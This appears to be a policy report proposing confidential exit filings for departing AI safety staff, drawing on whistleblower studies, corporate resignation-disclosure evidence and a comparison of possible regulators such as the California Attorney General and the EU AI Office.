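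- Four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.
- Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers.
- Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% ended up reporting to someone outside it.
- At least 77% reported while they still worked there.
- In at least 40% of cases, doubt that anyone would act was a reason not to report.

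The ranges allow for cases with missing information. For example, 57% is the share with known retaliation, and 67% is the share if every unclear case also involved it.

Beri and Baker think the 13% is probably low because famous cases seldom involve anonymous people and many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan carefully, rather than because few people want their names kept secret. They still recommend an anonymous channel. With only four out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%, even if the 30 people had been typical.

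The retaliation figures have a similar problem. The sample includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, leaving out those whose reports failed and those who decided not to report. Retaliation may also have helped make some of the people in the sample famous. The figures show that retaliation is a real danger, but they can't be used to estimate how often an AI researcher should expect it.

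If the finding about timing holds more widely, the regulator should not rely on exit filings alone. Most of these people spoke up before they left, so it should take the same kind of statement from current staff. Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, perhaps more than the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. An AI regulator that did this should pay the same share for warnings given before and after departure, or people might save a warning for their exit form.

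### Who would receive the filings

A confidential filing's usefulness depends on the office that reads it. Five existing bodies could plausibly read these filings, and their powers differ widely.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already takes confidential reports about frontier AI. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and requires Cal OES to review those reports. Cal OES "may" review reports from members of the public, so there is no guarantee that it will read a former employee's warning. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* accepts incident reports and summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, but has no category for departures.

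The Attorney General receives disclosures from AI employees and can sue developers that break SB 53. Both these disclosures and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A researcher should know before she writes that other offices may see her statement.

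California's powers may soon grow. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement from 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 others (2026), also concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is hiring AI specialists. Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Moves like these make penalties for leaks more important.

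The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal office for testing frontier models, has strong technical staff but no enforcement power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. In April, the White House removed the office's chosen leader, a researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments. SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority", which probably includes CAISI, so a California researcher could safely send it a warning, but CAISI would have no power to act on it.

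The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the five. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

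But the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the Office to be more active.

The Office also has a reporting channel, which opened in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions and checking progress through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An AI exit filing should copy the inbox, so that the recipient can ask about vague answers. However, the channel is only for suspected breaches of the AI Act.

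The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed weaknesses the institute found in their models. Like CAISI, the institute has no direct regulatory powers, although it works closely with other parts of government. Developers could respond to an investigation by giving it less access to their models, so it would have a reason not to pursue a departing employee's complaint forcefully.

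| Recipient | Power over developers | Staff | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports, but cannot order a shutdown | AI staffing unclear | Exempt from public-records law, but may share reports | Answers to the governor |
| California Attorney General | Can sue | AI staffing unclear | Same exemption and sharing rules | Elected separately from the governor |
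| CAISI | None | Small, with strong expertise | No special rules for exit filings | Exposed to White House pressure |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, restrict models and fine | 36 in the evaluation unit | Secure, anonymous inbox | Part of the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than three times CAISI's | No special rules for exit filings | Part of government, and relies on developers' cooperation |

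In California, the Attorney General would be the better recipient because the office can go to court and does not answer to the governor. The Office of Emergency Services could judge the technical claims. In Europe, the AI Office is the obvious choice. CAISI and the UK institute would be more useful as advisers. The regulator would send them a description of the hazard without naming the person who reported it.

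### Guarding against a passive regulator

An agency with legal powers may still fail to act. Harry Markopolos, one of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, warned the SEC for years that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, and the agency failed to stop it. Part of the SEC's problem is the number of reports it receives. In the 2024 fiscal year it received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees sift them. That is roughly 500 to 830 per employee. Exit filings would number in the dozens or low hundreds, so a small team could read every one. Investigating them would take more people, especially people who understand model testing.

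Response deadlines would let the departing person see whether their report was being handled. SB 53 already requires large developers to send monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger through the company's own channel, according to FindLaw, but it does not require the Attorney General to send them. The EU's Whistleblower Directive normally gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases. An exit rule could adopt the seven-day and three-month deadlines, and require a phone call within one business day if the person says a release is imminent.

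A regulator can acknowledge a report automatically, so someone outside its chain of command should also see the files. An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency's own failures, could receive a copy of every hazard report and check a random sample of closed cases. SB 53 allows the two California offices to send reports to the Legislature, but an office that had ignored a warning would have little reason to volunteer it. The rule should require the regulator to privately tell a small legislative committee about every serious hazard still unresolved after 90 days. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so the committee should get the name of the person who reported the hazard only if it cannot do its work without it.

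The regulator should also publish figures on its own performance, such as the share of filings it acknowledged on time and the median time to a decision. In a year with few cases, these would need to be pooled in the same way as the hazard figures.

If all of this fails, the departing person should be free to go public. The Directive protects people who do so if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time allowed. Suppose the researcher files on 1 March 2027. The regulator would have to acknowledge her statement by 8 March and tell her by 1 June what it had done. If it had taken no meaningful step by then, she could say publicly that she had reported a missing biological-risk test and that nobody had acted. She still could not publish model weights or instructions for making a weapon.

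Before speaking publicly, a departing employee should have to give the regulator and the inspector general ten business days' notice. They could ask her to remove dangerous details, but could not stop her from speaking without a court order. The regulator might open a token investigation just to keep her quiet, so the inspector general should decide whether its steps were meaningful. If an honest investigation needs more than three months, the regulator could ask the inspector general for a single extension and would have to explain the reason to the employee.

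## Keeping stated reasons from becoming boilerplate

A regulator needs specific information to act on, but companies that have to explain a departure usually write something that could apply to almost anyone. This has happened in several countries with quite different rules.

### Why explanations become empty

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a developer on friendly terms. She is tired, she has a better offer, and she is worried because a manager dropped a failed test from a safety report. If the exit form asks why she left, "to pursue other opportunities" is a true answer that suits both her and the company. The company avoids a possible lawsuit, questions from the regulator and bad press before a launch. The researcher keeps a good reference and avoids lowering the value of her shares. The regulator has no say in the wording, and the form doesn't tell it about the dropped test.

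Company directors have similar incentives. Eckstein and Granov (2024) explain in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* that directors who resign in protest can get a reputation as troublemakers and struggle to find another board seat. Many also own shares in the company or have friends on the board. Two Delaware court decisions in 2013 raised the fear that directors who resigned in protest could be personally liable for failing the shareholders.

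A specific reason can also lead to a dispute. In September 2026 a director of Coforge, an Indian IT services firm, resigned citing differences and tension between directors. The company called his claims "unfounded" and an "afterthought", and said he had resigned after an internal audit review flagged governance lapses, according to Business Standard's *Coforge NRC chair resigns citing differences, tension between directors* (2026). Whoever is right, other directors can see that citing a busy schedule would have been safer.

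Even a company that explains a departure may word the explanation to guard against a lawsuit. When Israel's securities regulator demanded an explanation for Amir Barnea's exit from the board of Bank Hapoalim, the bank admitted that he had resigned under pressure. Globes' *Hapoalim admits Barnea was pressed to resign* describes the bank's notice as convoluted, apparently in part to protect the bank from a class action.

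People also copy wording that has caused no trouble before. Sandeep Khurana, a director of the Indian construction company Modulex, looked on the stock exchange's website for a resignation letter to use as a template. He wrote that most of the letters he found gave "pre-occupation" as the reason (Modulex's *Intimation regarding the resignation of Mr. Sandeep Khurana, Independent Director* (2023)). Instead of copying them, he wrote 25 pages about his treatment, including the threats of legal action he received after making whistleblower complaints.

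Copying makes the problem worse over time. The first company to file under a new rule may think hard about what to write. If nobody objects, its lawyers reuse the wording and other companies borrow it. Once most filings are vague, a specific one attracts attention, so the next company has even more reason to be vague. A company faces consequences for vagueness only if a reader follows up, but Eckstein and Granov found that the SEC rarely penalises a company for a poor exit disclosure alone.

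### Evidence from auditors, directors and chief executives

The closest evidence comes from the auditor-change filings on which an AI rule might be modelled. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied about 1,400 auditor firings and found that the disagreements and other concerns companies disclosed did not help predict a restatement, a later correction of the accounts (Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). Burks thinks companies disclose such concerns too rarely and inconsistently for them to have any predictive power.

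The date of the firing was more useful. Companies usually sign up an auditor early in the financial year, so a firing in the second half suggests that something changed their minds. Restatements were roughly 40% more likely when the firing came late, which would mean, for example, a 14% chance instead of 10%. Yet companies that fired an auditor late were no more likely to disclose a dispute. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* similarly found that companies switching auditors during the final phase of an audit did not disclose more adverse events, despite being riskier.

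Eckstein and Granov collected 3,825 resignation filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024, and only four disclosed a disagreement. The sample includes senior executives as well as directors, and companies don't have to report executives' disagreements, so the rate for directors alone would be somewhat higher. Some directors also leave because they are busy or old. But the study found cases where a disagreement seems to have gone unreported. Meta disclosed no disagreement when Peter Thiel left its board in 2022, although later press reports said he had objected to its metaverse plans at a board meeting.

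India goes further than the US auditor rule by requiring companies to report an independent director's resignation, and the reason for it, within 24 hours. Of the 668 independent directors who resigned in the 2026 financial year, 363 cited preoccupation and 156 cited personal reasons, together 78% of the total, according to Board Stewardship's *Independent Director Resignations Rise To 668 In FY26 Amid Oversight Focus*. Fewer companies now leave the reason blank, but most of the reasons they give instead are hardly more useful.

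Banka and Chaliawala (2025), in *Independent directors skip red flag details while quitting*, counted 22 independent directors in six years who voiced disagreements with management as they resigned. More than 3,100 others left early without doing so. Russell Reynolds' *Resignations Drove Premature Board Cessations of Independent Directors Serving India’s NSE Companies* found that 2% of independent directors who resigned from India's 200 largest companies mentioned a conflict.

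| Resignations | Share disclosing a disagreement or conflict | Source |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 directors and senior executives, 2016 to 2024 | 0.1% | Eckstein and Granov |
| Independent directors of Indian listed companies, six years | 0.7% | Banka and Chaliawala |
| Independent directors of India's 200 largest companies, 2024 | 2% | Russell Reynolds |

These low rates matter because many of those who left were not contented, as Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues found in *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*. When independent directors gave a vague reason, an unverifiable one or none, the company had tended to perform badly and continued to do so afterwards. Investors partly recognised this, and share prices fell. The published version, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* (2021), adds that investors still reacted too little, probably because the reasons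 sounded harmless.

Announcements about chief executives are just as hard to interpret. The research firm exechange gives each departure a "Push-out Score" from 0 (almost certainly voluntary) to 10 (openly forced). *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), by David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts, uses these scores to study 1,399 departures. Only words such as "terminated" or "removed" clearly indicated a forced exit. According to Board Agenda's *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (2022), about 10% of chief executives who "retired" had high scores, compared with 41% of those who "stepped down" and 56% of those who "resigned".

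exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) reports an average score of 5.7 across a larger sample of 2,705 departures. Chief executives who left for "personal reasons" averaged 7.2, and those leaving "to pursue other opportunities" averaged 7.6. Using these scores to show that the phrases are code for a firing is partly circular, because an unclear reason and odd wording each raise the score. Those two criteria could account for most of the gap from the average.

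### Does mandatory disclosure work at all?

In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared US companies' annual and quarterly reports with their own earlier ones. Most companies repeated much of the old text, including the section on risks. Those that made large changes tended to have lower share returns later, and investors were slow to notice the changes. An AI regulator should therefore compare each exit filing with the company's previous ones, because a small change to boilerplate may be more informative than the boilerplate itself.

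Auditors' reports used to be nearly identical from one company to the next. In 2013 the UK began requiring auditors of large listed companies to describe the main risks they had considered. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports (*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, 2018). Adding specific detail doesn't guarantee that readers will learn anything new.

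In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly that mandated disclosure seldom achieves its purpose. A disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and readers notice it, understand it and use it well. They argue that these steps fail so often that simpler forms don't help much, because people face too many disclosures and would rather not read any of them.

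Their main examples are ordinary people dealing with loan terms, medical consent forms and privacy policies. Exit filings, by contrast, would be few and would go to officials whose job is to read them. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), concluding that disclosure can work when users use the disclosed information in decisions they already make and companies then respond to those decisions.

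US mortgage data shows how a specialist can make a disclosure useful even when few borrowers would read it. Since 1975, lenders have had to report where they make home loans. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* analysed these figures for its series *The Color of Money* and found that local lenders made far more loans in white neighbourhoods than in Black neighbourhoods with similar incomes. Atlanta's largest banks soon pledged tens of millions of dollars in new loans for the neglected areas. The reporters could make this comparison because lenders had to report numbers and places rather than describe their attitude to race.

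Expert readers are not enough to keep stated reasons from becoming boilerplate. Professional investors read auditor-change filings, and those filings are still poor predictors of trouble. Investors can sell their shares, but they can't make the company answer follow-up questions, a power an AI regulator would need.

### One departure written three ways

If AI companies answered an open question as Indian companies do, about 80 of every 100 filings would cite workload or personal reasons, and one or two would mention a disagreement. The wording would differ a little: researchers would leave "to work on safety from outside" or to "get back to research", and companies would attribute dismissals to a "breach of policy". Departing researchers might be more candid in their own statements, which would go only to the regulator. The studies of directors and chief executives cover public explanations,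 so they can't show how much difference confidentiality would make.

Take an invented developer, Corvane, whose head of biological-risk testing, Maya Lind, resigns on 1 March 2027. Under an open question, Corvane might write:

> Maya Lind has decided to leave Corvane to pursue other opportunities. Her departure is not related to any disagreement with the company. We thank her for her many contributions.

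The second sentence could be true even if Lind had spent two months arguing about a failed test, as long as she left for better pay. Such a sentence rules out little, as a Starbucks regulatory filing from August 2024 shows. The filing said that its chief executive's departure was "not related to any disagreement" and also that the company had terminated him without cause, exechange reports. This is another reason to ask directly about unresolved concerns.

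A checklist would get more out of Corvane:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the person leave the role? | Resignation |
| Did she report a safety concern in writing in the past 12 months? | Yes, one |
| Has the company resolved it? | No |
| Did she object to a planned release? | Yes |
| Has any safety test stopped because she left? | None |
| When is the next planned release of a model she tested? | 22 March 2027 |

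From this the regulator would know that it should call Corvane soon, but not what to ask for. Dated facts about the concern would supply that:

> On 12 January 2027 Lind reported in writing to the head of research that the new model had failed test 14. On 19 January the head of research removed the result from the draft safety report because he thought the test was faulty. Lind objected in writing on 3 February. Nobody has repeated the test. The results are in the January evaluation folder.

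This version also gives Corvane's side, and the head of research may be right about the test. The regulator could demand the folder and ask why nobody had repeated the test when three weeks remained before the release. Every company should complete the checklist and add dated facts wherever it reports an unresolved concern or an objection to a release. That would keep most filings short while providing detail when it matters.

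### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported approach is to ask about facts instead of motives, although nobody appears to have compared the two on an exit form. In the auditor study, a date was a better guide to trouble than the stated concerns. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) found that companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their accounts after an independent director left unexpectedly, so a departure alone can be informative. An AI developer's exit form should ask when the person gave notice, when they stopped work and when the next release is due. Companies might learn to time dismissals for quiet months, but they can't easily control when someone resigns.

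Requiring companies to write "none" when they have nothing to report turns an omission into a statement that someone can challenge. Israel's standard form requires a company to state whether a resignation involves circumstances that investors should know about, as in the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange's *Immediate Report regarding a Senior Officer Ceasing to Serve in Position* (2025). On 15 March 2026 the discount retailer Max Stock (2026) answered that director Erez Nahum's resignation involved no such circumstances.

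The Israel Securities Authority disagreed. Two days later Max Stock published Nahum's reasons. Nahum claimed that the chair had improperly kept him out of a January board meeting and that the company had withheld documents he requested. The board replied that his claims were "unfounded and false" and arose from a personal dispute. Without the regulator's challenge, the "no" would have stood. The challenge put both accounts on record, though it didn't establish who was right.

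The SEC can follow up with a comment letter, which contains written questions about a company's filings. Roddel describes a 2010 letter in which the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had fired its auditor. The company complained that the auditor had misled it about its expertise and had assigned a main contact who was "still in school". Companies usually disclose far less than this. Burks and Stevens suggest that regulators ask about auditor firings regularly, since the SEC has changed the disclosure rule several times without much effect.

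A weak follow-up question may produce only more boilerplate. On 22 February 2021, India's National Stock Exchange emailed Abhinav Sharma asking him to clarify his resignation from a board. He answered the next day that there were no material reasons "other than personal reasons" (Sharma (2021)). Another director gave much the same answer, citing "pre-occupancy". The Israeli regulator had firmly maintained that something was missing, whereas an open request for clarification let the directors repeat themselves. A handful of cases can't prove that this explains the different results, but an AI regulator should ask about a particular test, date or document.

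The case for spot interviews rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Suppose a regulator interviews people after a random 20% of exits, and an interview exposes a false "none" half the time. The regulator then has a 10% chance of catching any one lie, and about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of catching at least one if the company lies about ten departures. That should worry a company that lies routinely, but a company hiding one serious problem may still take the risk. The regulator should always interview anyone who leaves shortly before a major release.

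Comparing the company's account with the departing person's is probably the strongest check when that person is willing to speak. The details in the Max Stock and Modulex cases came from the directors, and neither company volunteered them. But the comparison fails in a friendly exit, where both sides may have agreed on the same empty sentence. Separate factual questions make such agreement harder, because the two sides would have to coordinate their answers about dates, tests and documents.

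### When the checklist becomes routine

A checklist can turn into boilerplate too. On India's form, the company confirms that there are no material reasons for the resignation beyond those the director gave. Modulex attached Khurana's letter, left out a summary "for the sake of brevity", and wrote "Confirmed", without responding on the form to any of his accusations. An AI company's lawyers could likewise make a habit of entering "none" in every row.

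The form could require the company to name the person who searched for written concerns and list the records they checked, so that answering "none" takes some effort. The regulator should keep the main questions the same so that it can compare companies, but change one or two others each year so that it can spot answers pasted in from the year before.

The regulator can also look for developers that report unusually few unresolved concerns. Suppose companies generally report one in 30% of exits, but one developer reports none in 15 exits. If its true rate were also 30% and the exits were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.7^15, or about 0.5%. The developer may be better at resolving concerns, or its staff may have stopped putting them in writing. The regulator should interview some of the 15 people to find out.

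## Limiting harm to hiring, candour and careers

A company has good reason to fear an exit filing that names a failed test and the date a manager dropped it. The company can make such a filing less likely by dealing with safety concerns before anyone leaves, or by putting fewer people in a position to have them.

### How companies and staff might react

The most obvious way for a company to respond to a disclosure duty is to hire fewer people into covered roles. It might also hire the same number but select differently, since a recruiter choosing between two equally able testers may prefer the one who has never publicly argued with an employer. Outsiders would have trouble spotting either change, because people who were never hired don't file exit disclosures.

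Managers who know the company must list written objections may start asking staff to raise them in person instead. Talking is sometimes the better way to settle a disagreement, but the next tester can't look up a concern that nobody wrote down. Managers could also stop inviting safety staff to release-planning meetings. This would do the most damage, because a tester who first hears about a launch on the day it happens can't object to it or make it safer.

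A researcher may also choose an ordinary engineering job over a covered role because nobody announces when engineers leave. Someone already in a covered role may stay through an awkward release so that her exit doesn't look like a protest. She may also worry that her old colleagues will assume she reported them, whatever she wrote in her disclosure.

### The cost of another safety hire

A company that thinks only about money gains from another safety hire when

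V > p × C

where V is what the person is worth to the company after pay, p is the chance that their eventual exit leads to a damaging filing, and C is what that filing would cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's tenth safety hire is worth $3 million and each further hire is worth $100,000 less than the one before. With no exit rule, the company stops hiring at about 40 people. Now suppose a rule creates a 10% chance that each person's exit leads to a filing that costs the company $10 million in bad press, delays and investigations. Each hire then adds an expected cost of $1 million, and the company stops at about 30.

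Much of that cost depends on how unusual a filing is. If the rule required a filing only after a safety dispute, the public would treat each one as a warning. Requiring one for every covered exit, and leaving the reason out of the public part, would keep people from inferring a dispute from the filing alone. If this removed $8 million of the damage, the expected cost per hire would fall to $200,000 and the company would stop at about 38 hires.

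A minimum staffing rule would also help. If the regulator required 35 safety staff, a company that wanted 30 would have to keep five more. But the right number would be hard to set, and a company could reach it by moving inexperienced engineers onto the team. The regulator would do better to specify which tests a company must complete before a release and require it to show that it employs enough qualified people to do them.

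Neither routine filing nor a staffing minimum fully removes the preference for quiet people. If a damaging filing costs an employer $10 million, a candidate with a 20% chance of leaving one behind has an expected cost $1.8 million higher than a candidate with a 2% chance. Routine filing cuts this difference to $360,000, while a staffing minimum doesn't change it.

Making filings less costly also weakens a company's incentive to handle concerns properly. Suppose that handling them properly would cost $300,000 per employee and cut the chance of a damaging filing from 10% to 2%. If a filing costs the company $10 million, this saves $800,000 per employee on average, so it is worth doing. If a filing costs $2 million, it saves only $160,000, which is less than the company would spend. The regulator can restore the incentive by fining the company for the unresolved hazard itself, whether a leaver,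 a current employee or an inspector finds it. A company with too few testers would then face a greater risk of fines because it would be more likely to miss hazards.

The model probably exaggerates the effect on large teams. If nine testers already know about a failed test, a tenth adds little to the chance that someone will report it. The model also leaves out managers who want a strong safety team for its own sake.

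### What happened to directors and bankers

No one has tried an exit-filing duty on AI staff, so the evidence has to come from other jobs. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave company directors more work and more risk. Stock exchanges also began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. In *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Linck, Netter and Yang (2008) studied how boards changed at more than 8,000 companies and tracked pay in a smaller sample of large companies.

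Boards grew, because companies tended to add outside directors rather than remove insiders. Median pay per director rose from $74,488 in 2001 to $112,745 in 2004, or 51% after inflation, while chief executives' pay rose 24%. Audit committees met more than twice as often. Boards had fewer serving executives and more retired executives, lawyers and financial experts. Director turnover also increased.

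The law was not the only cause of this. Directors' pay had already risen 30% in the three years before 2001. Relative to the companies' market value, pay rose about as fast before the Act (27%) as after it (24%). The scandals, a recession and court decisions against directors also came in the same period. Linck and colleagues did not measure the benefits of the changes.

Directors also differ greatly from AI testers. They work part-time and can be personally liable. In January 2005, former Enron and WorldCom directors agreed to pay more than $20 million of their own money to settle lawsuits. An exit filing would create no such liability for an honest researcher. Still, the study suggests that companies required to fill a role may respond to a smaller supply of candidates by paying more. Without a staffing requirement, an AI developer could leave the post empty.

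In a sample of 90 companies, the smaller ones paid directors $3.19 per $1,000 of sales in 2004, about ten times the rate at the large ones. Smaller companies had also paid relatively more before the Act, and the sample was too small to show that the gap had widened. An AI rule could limit the burden on small companies by applying only to frontier developers and keeping the form short for ordinary exits.

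The UK's regime for senior managers is a little closer, because it includes departure notices. In the PRA survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few had trouble recruiting heads of operations and chief risk officers, whose jobs carry broad responsibilities. A few thought the pool of non-executive directors had shrunk. Some also struggled to attract people from information technology, though these skills were already scarce.

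Half the firms thought the industry had become more averse to risk. Some interviewees warned that firms might avoid risk by replacing a senior manager with someone from a similar background. An AI company could similarly choose testers who keep quiet. The PRA lacked the data to say whether the regime put off outside candidates, because its survey covered only firms and managers already inside the regime.

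When HM Treasury later asked whether the regime deterred firms or people from coming to the UK, respondents complained mostly about paperwork and slow approvals. A third said that delays in approving senior managers hurt the UK's competitiveness. An exit filing would not cause such delays, because it requires no approval before a person starts work. However, the UK regime makes managers answer for their own conduct, whereas an AI tester might worry mainly about what a former employer thinks of her statement, and the survey provides little evidence about that concern.

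### Careers after whistleblowing

Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, examined up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. According to the lawsuits, employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16% and demoted them in about 6%. There was no retaliation in 21% of cases.

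Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year. The next job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. But 35% changed industry, which may be a serious loss for someone who has spent years learning to test AI models. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep a profile.

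The researchers then compared whistleblowers with similar colleagues from the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years after the lawsuit. The researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so the figures are a rough guide to actual earnings. Rank-and-file employees bore nearly all of the loss, while middle and senior managers lost little.

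These results are milder than those from the famous cases that Beri and Baker collected, but they may not apply to AI. A fraud whistleblower has far more possible employers than an AI researcher. The people in the study could also expect about $140,000 from their lawsuits, while an AI researcher who reports a lawful danger might receive nothing. But a company can't fire or demote someone who files as she leaves, and a confidential statement is less visible than a lawsuit.

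If the pattern holds in AI, junior testers need the most protection, which is another reason not to require a separate notice for each of them.

### Fear without a filing duty

AI safety researchers already have reasons to keep quiet. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argues that career and funding incentives push people towards cooperating with the companies rather than criticising them, and that junior researchers are especially cautious. He says that having a mentor at a frontier company is very highly valued, and that some people apply for safety fellowships mainly to get a job at one. He has also heard people worry about antagonising Anthropic. Most of this is his impression of the field, not a measurement, but the incentives he describes are plausible. The October dismissals at OpenAI are unlikely to have made the remaining staff feel safer.

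Some people speak out while still employed. As Nolan reported, senior Anthropic employees publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning after he resigned. However, they led teams and were discussing the risks posed by the whole industry. A junior tester with evidence against her own manager is in a much weaker position.

A routine filing could reduce this fear by giving people an option between silence and a public fight. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares and then faced questions from reporters. A researcher with a similar worry could wait for her shares to vest, return the same form as everyone else and start her next job without posting anything. Waiting is risky if the danger is urgent, which is another reason to take statements from current staff.

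### Should safety staff stay or leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told safety-minded staff that it was time to leave (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of releasing the next model. He accepted that staff had real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. Bengio has an interest in which staff leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit them.

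Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many former colleagues felt trapped, because less conscientious people would take over if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He thought the public would not support limits on AI progress without seeing what was happening inside the companies.

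Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving in the other direction, from a grant-maker to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. The case for taking such jobs depends largely on who would do them otherwise. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that an empty post will go to someone just as talented who doesn't care about the risk of human extinction. That person would be more likely to patch the current model for release than to study problems that matter for later ones. He also thinks people have more influence as employees, and that resigning carries more weight than never having joined. He advises people to announce in advance what would make them quit.

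A commenter replied that if replacements were just as good, safety-minded people could leave without doing harm and work for organisations such as METR, which also struggle to find staff. The commenter doubted this, because companies sometimes leave these roles empty or fill them with weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that an equally able replacement would still work on whatever the employer wanted, though he agreed that anyone with a better safety job outside should take it.

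Exit filings would provide some evidence on this dispute by showing how long posts stayed empty, who filled them and which work stopped. OpenAI took ten months to find a permanent head of preparedness, which suggests that good replacements are not always readily available, at least for senior jobs. Filings would provide much less evidence on whether the people who stayed had changed any decisions.

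The rule should not favour either choice. If many people followed Bengio's advice in the same month, the regulator would receive many filings prompted by one essay and perhaps by no new hazard. The form should therefore let people say that they left over the general direction of AI, separately from any specific danger. Halberstadt's advice also has a drawback, since a nervous company would avoid hiring a candidate who publishes the conditions under which they would resign.

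### Safeguards and what they leave behind

| Possible harm | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety hires | File for every covered exit, and require enough staff for mandatory tests | Companies may hire only the minimum |
| Avoiding likely objectors | Ban questions to candidates about past exit statements | Recruiters can still judge temperament |
| Keeping concerns out of writing | Let staff record spoken concerns in a log that managers cannot edit | Some people will not use the log |
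| Excluding safety staff from decisions | Have a named safety lead record an opinion before each release | Managers may settle the matter earlier |
| Avoiding covered roles | Keep reasons out of the public notice | The exit itself is still public |
| Delaying an exit | Take statements from current staff | Equity may still keep people in place |
| Fear of looking disloyal | Give every leaver the same form | Former colleagues may still suspect them |

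If the log had to contain every passing doubt, managers would have too many entries to handle and people would stop thinking aloud. An employee should be able to decide that a concern is serious enough to record, and the manager should then have to answer it. The auditor rule, which also counts spoken warnings, is a precedent.

The ban on asking about past statements would be easy to evade. An interviewer can ask a candidate how she handled her last disagreement, which is a reasonable question for almost any job. A rule also cannot stop her former colleagues from sharing their opinions of her with each other. In a field with so few employers, those conversations may matter more than any official reference, and they can happen even if she reported nothing.

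Disclosure duties will also inevitably make discussions somewhat less frank. A research lead who wants to say "I think this test is useless" may hesitate in front of someone who might later quote the remark to a regulator. The company can reduce the risk by recording why it rejected the test, but this takes time and makes the discussion more formal.

To find out whether these harms occur, the regulator should collect figures for at least a year before the duty begins on the number of safety staff, how long vacancies last, how many concerns people record and how often safety leads join release decisions. If these figures worsened after the duty began, the regulator would have reason to look more closely. They could not isolate the effect of the rule, because there are only a few developers and so much else in AI is changing. Directors' pay could not isolate the effect of Sarbanes-Oxley either.

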